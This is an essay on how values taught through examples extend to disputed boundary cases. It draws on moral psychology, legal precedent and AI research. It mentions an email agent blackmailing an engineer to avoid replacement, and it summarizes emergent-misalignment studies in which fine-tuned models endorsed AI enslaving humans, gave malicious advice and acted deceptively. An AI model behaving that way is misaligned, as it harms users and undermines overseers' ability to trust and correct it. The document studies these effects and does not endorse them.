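Most of these studies also tested cases unlike the training examples, but not cases on which competent judges disagree. For example, hardly anyone thinks an email agent should blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) did use disputed cases. They selected 171 moral dilemmas on which three ethical theories didn't all give the same answer. They trained a small model on 119 of them and tested it on 50 others. In one dilemma from their collection, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian answer was to kill him, while duty-based ethics and virtue ethics favoured refusing.

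The model earned a reward for choosing the option that a particular theory supported, and a smaller one for using words associated with that theory. On a scale from 0 to 1, its preference for utilitarian answers on the new dilemmas rose from 0.21 to 0.96, and its preference for duty-based answers from 0.21 to 0.66. Training on virtue ethics, which the model already favoured, brought no improvement. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because An and Du chose the best point in each training run by its score on the test dilemmas. They also didn't train a model on the decisions alone, so we can't tell whether rewarding the vocabulary of each theory helped.

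Still, the model seems to have extended two of the theories to dilemmas it hadn't seen. It could do this because An and Du had already decided which theory should take priority. Everyday reasons usually aren't ranked this way. A parent may have explained that an honest answer respects someone who asks for it, and that criticism in front of others humiliates people. When the classmate reads out the poem and asks what is wrong with it, both reasons apply, and the child still has to decide which matters more.

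## The view that boundary cases must be decided, not inferred

A parent who hears about the poem that evening may not know the answer either. The parent could say that the child should have answered honestly or offered to talk after class, and could defend either answer with reasons the family already accepts. On this view, many boundary cases, like the poem, have no settled answer when they come up, so a learner has no correct answer to infer. Someone has to decide, and the decision becomes part of what the value means.

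The view concerns cases that competent people dispute. A child who reads out a dead man's faults at his funeral isn't one of them, since nearly everyone would agree that the child was wrong. People who hold the view can accept that learners infer a great deal from examples and reasons. But they think inference can't settle some cases, and that a learner who doesn't notice when it has reached one will mistake its own choice for the teacher's value.

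### How often people change their answers

In a classic study of how unsettled ordinary categories are, McCloskey and Glucksberg (*Natural categories*, 1978) asked students whether various things belonged to categories such as fish or sports, and repeated the questions a month later. About 17% of the answers differed from the majority's, and students changed 12% of their own answers.

In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) repeated the exercise with 60 students, 132 items and six categories. Three categories were ordinary (fish, sports and tools), and three grouped things by purpose, such as things you rescue from a burning house. On average, the students changed 16% of their answers for the ordinary categories and 19% for the others. Only eight of the 132 items got the same answer from every student both times, and all eight were clear members: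 goldfish, trout, skiing, swimming, tennis, axe, hammer and, for the burning house, people.

The researchers wanted to know what had changed in the students' minds. Two people may agree that a sport requires physical effort but disagree about whether hiking requires enough of it. This disagreement over how much is needed is called *vagueness of degree*. A third person may think that a sport requires competition, and so count chess but not hiking. Using a different criterion in this way is called *vagueness of criterion*. Psychologists had generally assumed that different people might use different criteria, but that one person's inconsistent answers came from a shifting threshold.

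To test this, Verheyen and colleagues fitted a statistical model that groups people by their pattern of answers. Within a group, each item has a value β for how well it meets the group's criterion, and each person has a threshold θ. The probability of a "yes" rises along an S-shaped curve as β − θ increases, and is 50% when the two are equal. A person who becomes stricter drops the weakest items first, while a person who changes criterion drops some strong items and adds some weak ones, so the model moves them to the other group. For at least one category, the model put 73% of the students in a different group when they answered the second time.

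That figure probably overstates how common such changes are, because the researchers chose categories for which people were already known to use different criteria, and mostly borderline items. But the changes matter for teaching because they can affect more than borderline cases. If a parent's threshold for harshness drifts a little, the child will occasionally see odd rulings on borderline cases. A parent who thinks of tact as sparing people's feelings one day and as respecting their wishes another can give conflicting rulings even on cases that are clear under either understanding.

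### A ceiling on scores for boundary cases

People change their moral judgments at a similar rate. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong of dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several. Depending on the dilemma, 8% to 20% of people switched sides when asked again about a week later. Most of these changes don't seem to come from reconsidering the dilemmas, since people who had switched once were more likely to switch again when asked a third time, and few said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about them.

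Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people saw the same six pairs of patients up to 20 times over two weeks, mixed in with many other pairs. Three of the six pairs were easy, and three were controversial because the considerations conflicted. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and the second only 10, but the second had an elderly dependent and had waited two years longer. People chose the second patient 53% of the time.

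On the easy pairs, people chose their own more frequent answer at least 99% of the time. On the controversial pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time, took longer to respond, and changed their answers more often on the pairs they found harder. This inconsistency limits how well any system can predict such answers. The table gives the highest average score each of three kinds of predictor could reach. The first two rows come directly from the study's averages, and the third is a calculation that assumes each answer is independent of the last.

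| Predictor | Easy pairs | Controversial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the majority's answer | 99% | 63% |
| Gives each person that person's usual answer | 99% | 87% |
| Repeats one earlier answer from the same person | 99% | about 81% |

So a model that gives everyone the same answer and matches 60% of people's choices on cases like these scores close to the maximum possible, although 60% looks poor. A score of 95% would be suspicious, because the model might have seen the answers in training. The maximum depends on the cases, so a developer who wants to interpret a score on boundary cases has to ask the human judges the same questions at least twice.

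The participants scored 87% on this measure of stability over 20 presentations. Someone who picked patients at random would still score about 59%, because the measure counts whichever patient that person picked more often. Most participants therefore had a fairly definite view of their own, even about pairs that divided the group almost evenly. This means that a learner serving one person has a view to infer in most disputed cases. But no amount of data about individual opinions can determine the group's answer until somebody chooses a way to combine them.

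### Vehicles in the park

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart reached a similar conclusion by thinking about rules. He imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this the *open texture* of general words. They have a core of clear cases and a fringe of cases that neither the word nor the rule settles.

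Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, quotes Hart's view that lawmakers face two handicaps, "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". They can't foresee every combination of circumstances, and they haven't yet decided what they want in the ones they didn't foresee. Better foresight would reduce their ignorance, but they would still have to decide what they want. In Hart's example, lawmakers ban vehicles from a park to keep it peaceful and quiet. When a child brings a toy car, the lawmakers must choose how much quiet to give up for the children's pleasure, which they hadn't decided before. In Hart's account, a court that faces such a case has to strike a balance between competing interests, and by doing so makes the rule's aim more definite.

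Hart's critics thought he gave up on inference too early. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller asked about some local patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet many people would doubt that the rule was meant to exclude it. Fuller argued that we read rules in light of their purpose, in easy cases as well as hard ones. Purpose does settle many cases that wording leaves open, as the experiments with explained values would suggest. It settles fewer when purposes conflict, which is why the toy car is a hard case.

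Ronald Dworkin made a more radical objection. He held that even a hard case nearly always has a right answer, which follows from the principles that best fit and justify the earlier decisions taken together. On his account, judges disagree because those principles are hard to find, and a judge who says the law doesn't settle a case has stopped looking too soon. A moral realist could likewise say that disagreement about the kidney patients shows that the question is hard, and perhaps that some people are wrong about it.

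Data about inconsistent answers can't refute this objection, because we would expect inconsistency whether a question has no answer or has one that is hard to find. But the objection may make little practical difference to a teacher. If there is a right answer about the poem and careful, well-informed people still can't agree on it, the child can't reliably learn it from them. The parent must still choose what the child should do, although the choice could then be mistaken rather than merely arbitrary.

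Caputo thinks that developers of AI models face almost the same problem as judges. Judges extrapolate from precedents and models from training data, and in both cases several extrapolations may fit equally well. A judge then chooses based on considerations such as justice or policy, and publishes reasons that guide later judges. A language model also produces an answer, but it may give no sign that others would have fit equally well.

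### Starting from clear cases

Casuistry is an older way of making such decisions. Theologians and lawyers of the 14th to 17th centuries used the term for moral reasoning that examines the circumstances of particular cases instead of strictly applying a theory (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Case Repositories*). A casuist starts with a case everyone agrees on, such as an unprovoked lie told for profit, and then changes one circumstance at a time. The casuist's opinions become more tentative as the cases get further from the clear ones.

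Casuistry got a bad name because a clever practitioner could find a precedent to excuse almost anything. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended it in their 1988 book *The Abuse of Casuistry*. Both had worked with an American commission on the ethics of medical research in the 1970s, where they noticed that members often agreed about what to do in a particular case but gave quite different principles for it. If that is typical, people may be able to settle boundary cases one at a time without first settling their theories, but an agreed ruling can also hide a disagreement that appears in the next case.

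The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy argued that the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. His best-known example is a borrowed book. Having borrowed it from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but if you learn that they stole it from a library, it may be no reason at all. Similarly, in matters of tact, a remark's ability to make everyone laugh usually counts in its favour, but counts against it if the laughter is at a shy person's expense. Dancy concluded that moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles, a position called *particularism*.

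If Dancy is right, a learner can't judge a new case just by learning from examples how much each feature counts and then adding up the weights. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, by Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, nevertheless presents a system that does something close to this. It takes cases with known answers and searches for weights that reproduce those answers, repeatedly varying its best guesses and keeping the improvements. To allow for context, it gives each reason a default weight that other facts can raise, lower or cancel. For example, the theft cancels the reason to return the book to the borrower's friend.

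This is a sensible compromise, and it shows what examples can fail to teach. A learner that has seen a hundred borrowed books, none of them stolen, can give borrowing the right weight and still not know that theft cancels that weight.

### Ranking reasons one decision at a time

Earlier decisions limit how courts may decide hard cases. The philosopher John Horty has worked out a precise account of those limits, called the *reason model* of precedent. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, he argues that courts gradually build a shared ranking of reasons, each adding to it in response to the case at hand.

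The model describes each case by its factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other. A court picks a winner and gives as its reason one or more of the factors favouring that side. The decision ranks that reason above the opposing factors in the case, both all together and in any smaller combination. Later courts may reach any decision that doesn't reverse a ranking already made. If only one outcome meets this condition, the court must reach it, but if both do, the court is free to choose.

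*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) gives a symbolic example with two precedents. Its structure also fits two rulings about tact, one about a friend at a party whose skirt is caught in her tights and one about an uncle who asks at the dinner table whether his cake is dry.

| Case | Factors for saying it | Factors against | Ruling | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
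| Friend's skirt | she can still fix it; she is a friend | others can hear; it will sting | say it | she can still fix it |
| Uncle's cake | he asked | others can hear; it will sting | don't say it | it will sting |

The rulings establish two rankings, with ">" meaning "outranks":

she can still fix it > others can hear + it will sting

it will sting > he asked

The child then sees a stranger with the same problem. The stranger can still fix it, but others can hear and the remark will sting. To justify silence, the child would have to rank the sting, the audience or both above the stranger's being able to fix the problem, but the parent ranked them the other way in the ruling about the friend. The child must therefore speak to be consistent with the precedents. The lesson isn't limited to friends, because the parent didn't include friendship in the reason. If the parent had given no reason,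 a cautious learner would have had to assume that both factors in favour of speaking were needed, and the stranger's case would have stayed open.

The poem is a different case because the examples don't settle it. Suppose it has already gone to the printer, so the classmate can't fix it, and she doesn't mind criticism. She has asked for an opinion, and others can hear. Answering honestly would put the request above the audience, and holding back would do the reverse. The uncle's case established only that the sting outranks the request, so neither choice contradicts the examples, and the parent has to decide. If the parent rules that the child should answer because the classmate asked, that ruling also settles the next case with the same factors.

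The model also sensibly handles considerations that were absent from every precedent. If the stranger with the caught skirt is giving a eulogy, speaking up would interrupt a funeral. The child could rank that new factor above the stranger's ability to fix the skirt and still be consistent with the earlier ruling, so the case is open again. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent. The exemplar formula, by contrast, returned the same 0.92 confidence for a remark after six unfamiliar features were added.

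The model depends on someone having listed the factors and said which side each one favours. For Dancy, that is most of the difficulty, because a factor that changes sides from case to case has no fixed place in the ranking. The model also assumes that precedents don't contradict each other. In an example from *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), a court rules for the plaintiff in one case, then for the defendant in another where the plaintiff's case is even stronger. The precedents may then require a third case to be decided for both sides. Legal systems can resolve such conflicts by the rank of the courts or the dates of the decisions. Someone who collected rulings by asking people once about cases like the controversial kidney pairs would probably find many such conflicts.

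### Decided cases for language models

Several researchers have proposed giving AI systems something like a body of precedent. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that vague wording is useful in law because people who disagree about the details can still agree to pass a statute, and later officials can adapt it. But legal systems also have ways to control vagueness: legislators amend statutes that courts have trouble applying, and courts can strike down criminal laws that are too unclear to guide anyone. AI alignment methods largely lack equivalents.

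Feng and colleagues proposed building a repository of cases in four steps, and tried parts of the process on requests for legal advice. They collected 33 initial questions, many from an online forum. In workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of answer would be appropriate and what their judgment depended on. For a question from the owner of a mobile game company, the experts wanted to know whether any players were children and what data the company collected. A language model then wrote variations of each question that changed details like these. Finally, members of the public were to rate five types of response to each case, from a refusal to a detailed answer.

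The variations are a good idea because they produce pairs of cases that differ in one respect, as a casuist would want. But Feng and colleagues suggest that cases on which people take no firm stance may not make strong precedents. If the builders leave those cases out, the repository will be reliable mostly on clear cases, where it is least useful to a model. Someone with authority would have to rule on the unclear cases, and a crowd's average rating may not count as a ruling.

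Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang tested the use of precedents in *Case Law Grounding* (2023). In their method, a person or a language model finds past cases that may be relevant, selects the comparable ones, and uses them to decide the new case. According to a later summary, precedents brought decisions closer to the correct answers than general rules did in most of the online communities they studied.

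Newer evidence suggests that current models don't use precedents as a court would. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 65 borderline requests for refunds and similar claims, under paraphrased policies from nine companies and agencies. In one, the hot water in a holiday rental runs out after ten minutes, and the policy covers amenities that don't work but not minor inconveniences. Three people judged 40 of these requests and found that the policy didn't directly decide 35 of them.

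Along with each request, the model saw three past cases that were nearly identical to it, except that their claims were either clearly stronger, such as a rental with no water at all, or clearly weaker, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. The researchers varied whether the record listed the past claims as approved, listed them as denied, or gave no decision. The table shows how often one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, approved the new request. It did so 51.5% of the time when it saw no past cases.

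| Recorded decision on the past cases | Stronger past claims | Weaker past claims |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Two of these results look like sound reasoning from precedent. If the company paid for a crooked shower head, it should pay for the lack of hot water, and if it refused a guest who had no water at all, it should refuse this one. The approval rates of 76.7% and 6.4% fit that logic. But approving a much stronger claim, or denying a much weaker one, doesn't determine how to decide a claim in between, and in both situations the model approved fewer requests than it did with no precedents. The middle row is even harder to defend. Past cases without decisions can't be precedents, yet stronger ones made the new request look weak by comparison. The two results that look sound may therefore come from this contrast combined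 with a tendency to copy recorded decisions.

The other six models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also showed the contrast, by 13 to 41 percentage points. The smaller ones tended to follow the recorded decisions, but the researchers detected no such tendency in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Ignoring the decisions was reasonable here, since the prompt told the models to apply the written criteria and many of the decisions were deliberately wrong. It would be a fault in a model whose developer had built a repository of decisions to settle what the criteria leave open. Yao and colleagues didn't test whether a model that knows the precedents are binding can tell a forced case from an open one, as the reason model would require.

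In *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, Canavotto (2023) instead proposes a hybrid system that would acquire its norms bit by bit. A program that stores an explicit ranking of reasons can at least report when its ranking does not decide a case, but it still needs something to recognize the factors in an ordinary conversation. A language model is the obvious candidate.

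### Noticing that two features have come apart

A repository helps only if the system detects that a new case isn't covered. Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of the company Aligned AI, has worked on this problem under the name *concept extrapolation*. In the CoinRun game, where the coin was always at the far right during training, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" fit the agents' experience equally well. Armstrong wants a system to keep both goals as candidates instead of settling on one. When it first sees a coin somewhere else, the two goals lead to different moves, and the system can then work out which goal its designers would prefer, act cautiously, or ask.

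One way to find useful questions is to train several classifiers together. Each must fit all the labelled examples, but training also rewards them for disagreeing with each other on unlabelled cases. The cases on which they disagree most are good ones to ask about. Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn developed such a method in 2022, in which a few additional labels are enough to choose among the classifiers. In 2023 Armstrong and colleagues reported that their agent had solved CoinRun without new rewards. That is evidence that a system can recover the intended goal after two features stop occurring together, without asking anyone.

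These demonstrations are much simpler than teaching tact. Their designers knew in advance which two features to separate, and a coin's position is easy to see. In conversation, every new case separates some features that used to go together. If a child's first lessons in tact all took place before lunch, for example, the child shouldn't need to ask whether tact works differently in the afternoon. A system that can't ask about everything must already have a good sense of which differences could matter. That sense comes from its inductive bias, so a system that can ask still needs to generalize well. Asking does lower the standard, because the system can recognize that a difference might matter without knowing which way it should count.

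### Acting before anyone has decided

One objection to this view is that a system that has to act can't always wait for a decision. While the classmate is standing in front of the class, the child can't go home and ask. A language model is in this position all the time, since its user expects a reply within seconds and the people with authority over its values aren't in the conversation.

How serious this is depends on the stakes. If a learner has a probability *q* of choosing wrongly, a wrong choice costs *L*, and waiting costs *D*, then waiting is worthwhile when

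q × L > D

In a case that could go either way, *q* is 0.5, so the learner should wait if a mistake would be more than twice as bad as the delay. An agent about to delete a company's records can usually stop to ask. A chatbot choosing between a frank and a gentle opinion of a poem usually has to answer without asking, and a mistake would do little harm.

Sometimes a response also fits every plausible reading of the value. The child could say, "Can I tell you after class?" That keeps both options open, unless the class takes it as a verdict on the poem. Refusing to answer isn't necessarily neutral either. If a person asks a model whether to confront a dying parent about an old injury, a polite refusal leaves that person alone with the decision, and an honest friend might think that unkind.

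A court also has to decide the dispute in front of it when the law is unclear, and it does so without claiming that the law already contained its answer. It gives its reasons, a higher court may reverse the decision, and a later court may find that its own case differs enough for the ruling not to apply. A model could handle boundary cases the same way, by telling the user that the question was open and passing the case on for review. Review matters more for a model because a judge's doubtful ruling affects only one dispute at first, while a model may make the same doubtful choice in thousands of conversations before anyone looks at it. The child with the poem will have to say something, but the parent can still hear about it that evening and confirm or overrule the answer before another classmate reads out a poem.

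## Does a taught value spread along the learner's own sense of similarity?

A child who has to answer before anyone has ruled on the poem will probably follow the lesson that the situation most resembles. In both prototype and exemplar models of learning, a value taught through a few cases extends to new cases the learner finds similar, and does so more weakly as the similarity falls. In the earlier examples, four yes/no features determined how similar two remarks were, but a real learner has its own sense of similarity, which the teacher can't see.

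Suppose the child thinks remarks are alike when they concern the same kind of thing. A remark about spinach in someone's teeth then seems close to one about a stain on a shirt and far from one about a weak line in a poem. The parent thinks remarks are alike when they affect the listener in the same way. The same lessons will lead the two of them to apply tact to different remarks, although neither has forgotten anything or reasoned badly. If the parent knew which remarks the child finds alike, the parent could predict many of the child's mistakes. Researchers have therefore tried to measure whether a learner's sense of similarity matches ours and, where it doesn't, to map it before the teaching starts.

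### Learners that borrow a sense of similarity

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) ran an early test in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay for a taxi ride, and no longer bringing wine to the home of a friend recovering from alcoholism. Groups of 20 people rated the actions on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were, pair by pair.

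The learner was a simple program with a fixed table of similarities between actions. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of several actions and received a noisy version of people's average rating for it. It learned from only 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without feedback, so it could judge them only by their similarity to the first 25. The researchers ran the program with similarity tables from 20 different language models and checked whether the more human-like tables led to better choices.

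They also worked out in advance which errors in a table should matter most. In their simplest case, the learner knows the scores y₁ and y₂ of two taught cases and has to predict the score of a new one:

prediction = g × (y₁ + y₂) ÷ (1 + p)

Here *g* is the new case's similarity to each taught case, and *p* is the taught cases' similarity to each other. Dividing by 1 + p keeps two nearly identical taught cases from counting twice. Suppose both taught cases have a score of 1, and the teacher's values are g = 0.6 and p = 0.2, which gives a prediction of 1. A learner who puts *g* at 0.4 but gets *p* right predicts 0.67. A learner who gets *g* right but puts *p* at 0.4 predicts 0.86. An error in *g* distorts the prediction more than an error of the same size in *p*.

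The results agreed. The table below gives the correlation between how human-like a similarity table was and the average rating of the new actions the program chose.

| What the program was learning | Human-likeness over all pairs | Human-likeness over taught–new pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | 0.60 |
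| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.06 |

Difficulty was the exception, perhaps because what counts as difficult depends on a person's abilities. In a control experiment, the new actions the program chose averaged 71.9 out of 100 for honesty when it used people's similarity ratings, and 47.9 when it used a table that compared only the length of the descriptions.

This is good evidence that a learner with our sense of similarity extends our values better. But people may have rated two actions as similar partly because they disapproved of both, in which case the human table already contained some of the answer. Even the most human-like of the 20 tables, from GPT-4, correlated with people's ratings at only 0.40. Wynn and colleagues also had nine language models, mostly chat models, make the choices directly. These models took so few immoral actions that human-likeness hardly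 mattered (correlation 0.1). The task was already too easy for chat models by 2024, so the study is better evidence of how similarity shapes learning than of what those models would learn.

### How human-like are language models' concepts?

Later work found much closer agreement, at least about objects. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the language model Llama 3 70B read descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had to supply the word. The similarity of the model's internal activity for different concepts correlated with people's similarity ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed set of numbers.

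The model did less well at picking the odd one out among three objects, agreeing with people 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and because people disagree with one another, the highest possible score is about 68%. Most of the model's errors came when people had chosen by colour or texture. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues sorted objects into categories such as animals and food by similarity to a prototype, they got the right category 91% of the time. An exemplar method did about equally well. They left abstract concepts, which would include honesty and tact, for later research.

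A high overall correlation can also hide the kind of error that matters at a boundary. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tested how models adjust a familiar generalization, such as that airplanes are fast, when the circumstances change. A change may be irrelevant (red airplanes) or weaken the generalization (airplanes with broken engines). The test covered 199 generalizations and 12 models that had been through only their main training.

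An irrelevant detail shouldn't make the usual feature more likely, and the models mostly passed that check. In the best of them, a feature such as "fast" was at least about as probable for airplanes in general as for red airplanes in 95.5% of comparisons. But a model can pass even if it makes "fast" much less probable for red airplanes, and the researchers suspect that larger models mostly memorize the general statement. The models gave "fast" a lower probability after "airplanes with broken engines" than after "red airplanes" only 45% to 58% of the time, close to chance, and larger models were no better. On a third comparison, between broken engines and the contradictory "slow airplanes", they gave the right order only 10% to 24% of the time. The wording may partly explain that result, since the word "slow" probably makes any word about speed more likely.

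A child with this weakness might know that kind remarks are usually tactful but not notice when one is out of place at a funeral. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters and no training as an assistant, so current assistants may well do better. Still, many boundary cases differ from a clear case in one relevant circumstance, and agreement about which objects are alike is weak evidence of how a model treats such a difference.

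### When bad code led to bad advice

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known example of unexpected spread in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. This broad misbehaviour didn't appear when the training data included a harmless reason for the flaws, such as a lesson on computer security.

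The finding seems at first to count against the idea that behaviour spreads by similarity, since few people would say that a security flaw resembles bad advice to someone who is bored. Either training changed something more general than the model's response to similar cases, or the model treats these cases as more alike than people do. Researchers have developed both explanations.

The first is the persona selection model, which *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes. During its main training, a language model learns to imitate many characters, and later training makes one of them, a helpful assistant, the default. A character who slips security flaws into a customer's code is more likely to be malicious or sarcastic than to be a competent assistant. Training on such code therefore moves the model toward malicious or sarcastic characters, who also behave badly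 in other conversations.

By Bayes' rule, a few examples could be enough for a learner to infer a malicious character. Suppose the odds against a malicious character start at 1,000 to 1, and each piece of flawed code is three times as probable if the character is malicious. Ten pieces multiply the odds of malice by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which makes them about 59 to 1 in favour. If a user requests the code for a security class, most of this evidence disappears, because a helpful assistant would write the same code.

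Experiments on models' internals support this account. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found several patterns it calls misaligned personas. One of these patterns predicted whether a model would misbehave. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

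The strongest evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of one 14-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on bad examples from four unrelated domains used the same small part of the model's internal activity, already present before fine-tuning. When the researchers blocked that part during fine-tuning, broad misbehaviour fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. When they amplified it in the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on any bad examples, up to 45.4% of responses were misaligned.

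*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the account doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character explains everything the model does. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on malicious documents written by people didn't reliably cause broad misbehaviour, but fine-tuning on artificial pairs of instructions and responses with the same content did. Malicious content should suggest a malicious character in either form, so something about the form of the examples must matter too.

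### Misconduct that fades with distance

The second explanation still relies on similarity, but measures it inside the model. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used six models and four sets of bad examples: insecure code, and reckless advice on medicine, money and extreme sports. Before fine-tuning, they recorded each model's internal activity as it read the training prompts, and averaged the results to find the centre of the training data. They then measured how far each of 822 unrelated prompts lay from that centre. After fine-tuning the models, they had another model score the responses to those prompts for harmfulness.

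The closer a prompt was to the centre, the worse the response tended to be. The correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07, so the pattern came from the training. On this account, the bad behaviour spreads widely but unevenly, and the original model's sense of similarity predicts where it will be worst.

The correlation of −0.73 makes individual responses look more predictable than they are. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages. Averaging removes most of the differences between prompts that distance doesn't explain. If the trend is linear and those differences are random, a correlation of about −0.23 across single prompts would become −0.73 across groups of 20. The researchers also reported the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest,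 although they found the same trend in many other layers. For three of the four sets of bad examples, open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a harmful answer, tended to lie closer to the centre.

Li, Dai and colleagues present their result as evidence against the persona account. They argue that distance shouldn't matter if a bad character had simply replaced the assistant. To check this, they told four of the original models to act evil. The correlation with distance then ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 and averaged −0.08, compared with an average of −0.75 for the fine-tuned versions. They also found that the internal direction associated with misbehaviour differed between models. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

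These results count against one universal evil persona, but they don't rule out a character that comes out more strongly in situations like those where the model learned it. Distance from those situations would then predict where the character appears, and the character would explain what the model does there. The experiment that blocked a shared part of the model's activity is hard to explain by distance alone.

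The researchers also changed the format of the training data while keeping the content the same. For instance, they turned a conversation about blood donation into code that applied the same bad medical rule. Data in code format caused 52.5% less broad misbehaviour on average than data in advice format. This fits the distance account, because most test prompts look more like requests for advice than like programming tasks. It would also explain why Vetter and colleagues' documents had so little effect. Similarly, if one parent teaches tact through stories and another by correcting the child's own remarks, the lessons may not spread equally far, even if their substance is the same.

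### Distance from what?

Distance from the average of the training examples is a prototype measure. Unlike an exemplar measure, it doesn't take into account how the examples are spread around that average.

The difference matters when the examples form groups. Suppose half of a set of lessons in tact sit at 0 on a line (all about food) and half at 10 (all about clothes). Their centre is at 5, where there are no lessons. A prototype measure predicts less spread to a remark at 1 than to a remark at 5, because the remark at 1 is four units from the centre. The exemplar formula with c = 1 predicts the opposite, because the remark at 1 has a similarity of about 0.37 to each lesson about food, while the remark at 5 has a similarity of only about 0.007 to every lesson.

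In the appendix to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, the researchers measured straight-line distance as well as the angle between patterns of activity, averaged the activity over whole responses, and added prompts that they had earlier filtered out. The negative correlation mostly held across these variations. It reversed for one Google model trained on insecure code when they used straight-line distance, apparently because that measure mostly reflected the overall strength of the activity. But every variation measures distance to the centre rather than distance to the nearest training example or total similarity to all of them, so the study can't show whether bad behaviour spreads from a prototype or from remembered cases. The training sets are so uniform that the two approaches would probably agree on most prompts anyway.

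Distance also failed to predict the effects of small changes in wording. The researchers paraphrased eight questions or added a few random tokens to the end. For one question, the harmfulness score varied by an average of 52 to 74 points out of 100 after such additions, and distance predicted almost none of this variation, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.06. For paraphrases, the correlations were between −0.23 and +0.07. A more detailed measure did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but the researchers had to fit it to the fine-tuned model's answers, so nobody could have used it before training. If a few random tokens can change a response this much, one answer to a boundary case is weak evidence of where the model's boundary lies.

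### From taxes to starboard

Emergent misalignment starts from plainly bad examples, but Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) started from respectable ones in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base. In one version, the answers stressed efficient markets and government failure, and in another they stressed market failure and inequality. All the answers were dry, academic and defensible, and none mentioned a party or politician.

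Both models' answers shifted on topics that the training didn't cover, including criminal justice, health, education and culture. On a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left), the average shift on these topics was about 0.2 in the direction of the training. A 12-billion-parameter Google model shifted less, by 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. The GPT-4.1 models also answered opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, which could be scored without another model's judgment. The original model's answers were somewhat closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans. Right-leaning training almost removed that gap, and left-leaning training widened it.

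The researchers then put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt and told the model to keep the same perspective and values on all topics. The table compares the shifts.

| Questions | Method | Right-leaning examples | Left-leaning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New economics questions | fine-tuning on 200 | −0.26 | +0.24 |
| New economics questions | five in the prompt | −0.21 | +0.17 |
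| Other topics | fine-tuning on 200 | about −0.20 | about +0.20 |
| Other topics | five in the prompt | about −0.01 | about +0.15 |

Graham and colleagues conclude that a prompt is an easy way to preview the direction in which fine-tuning will push a model, though not how far. That holds for the left-leaning examples, but with the right-leaning ones, the prompt reproduced most of fine-tuning's shift on economics and almost none of it on other topics. A developer who relied on the preview would have expected the change to stay within economics. One likely reason is that GPT-4.1 already leaned left, and five examples may be too few to overcome that on topics they don't mention.

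The political shift shows that a human-like sense of similarity can cause problems. Views on taxes don't logically imply views on prison sentences, but in a given country the same people often hold both. A model trained on what people write has presumably learned this, so it may treat the two views as alike because of who expresses them, although the teacher meant to teach only the economic views. In the same way, a child whose examples of tact all come from a formal grandmother may also learn her views on table manners and thank-you letters.

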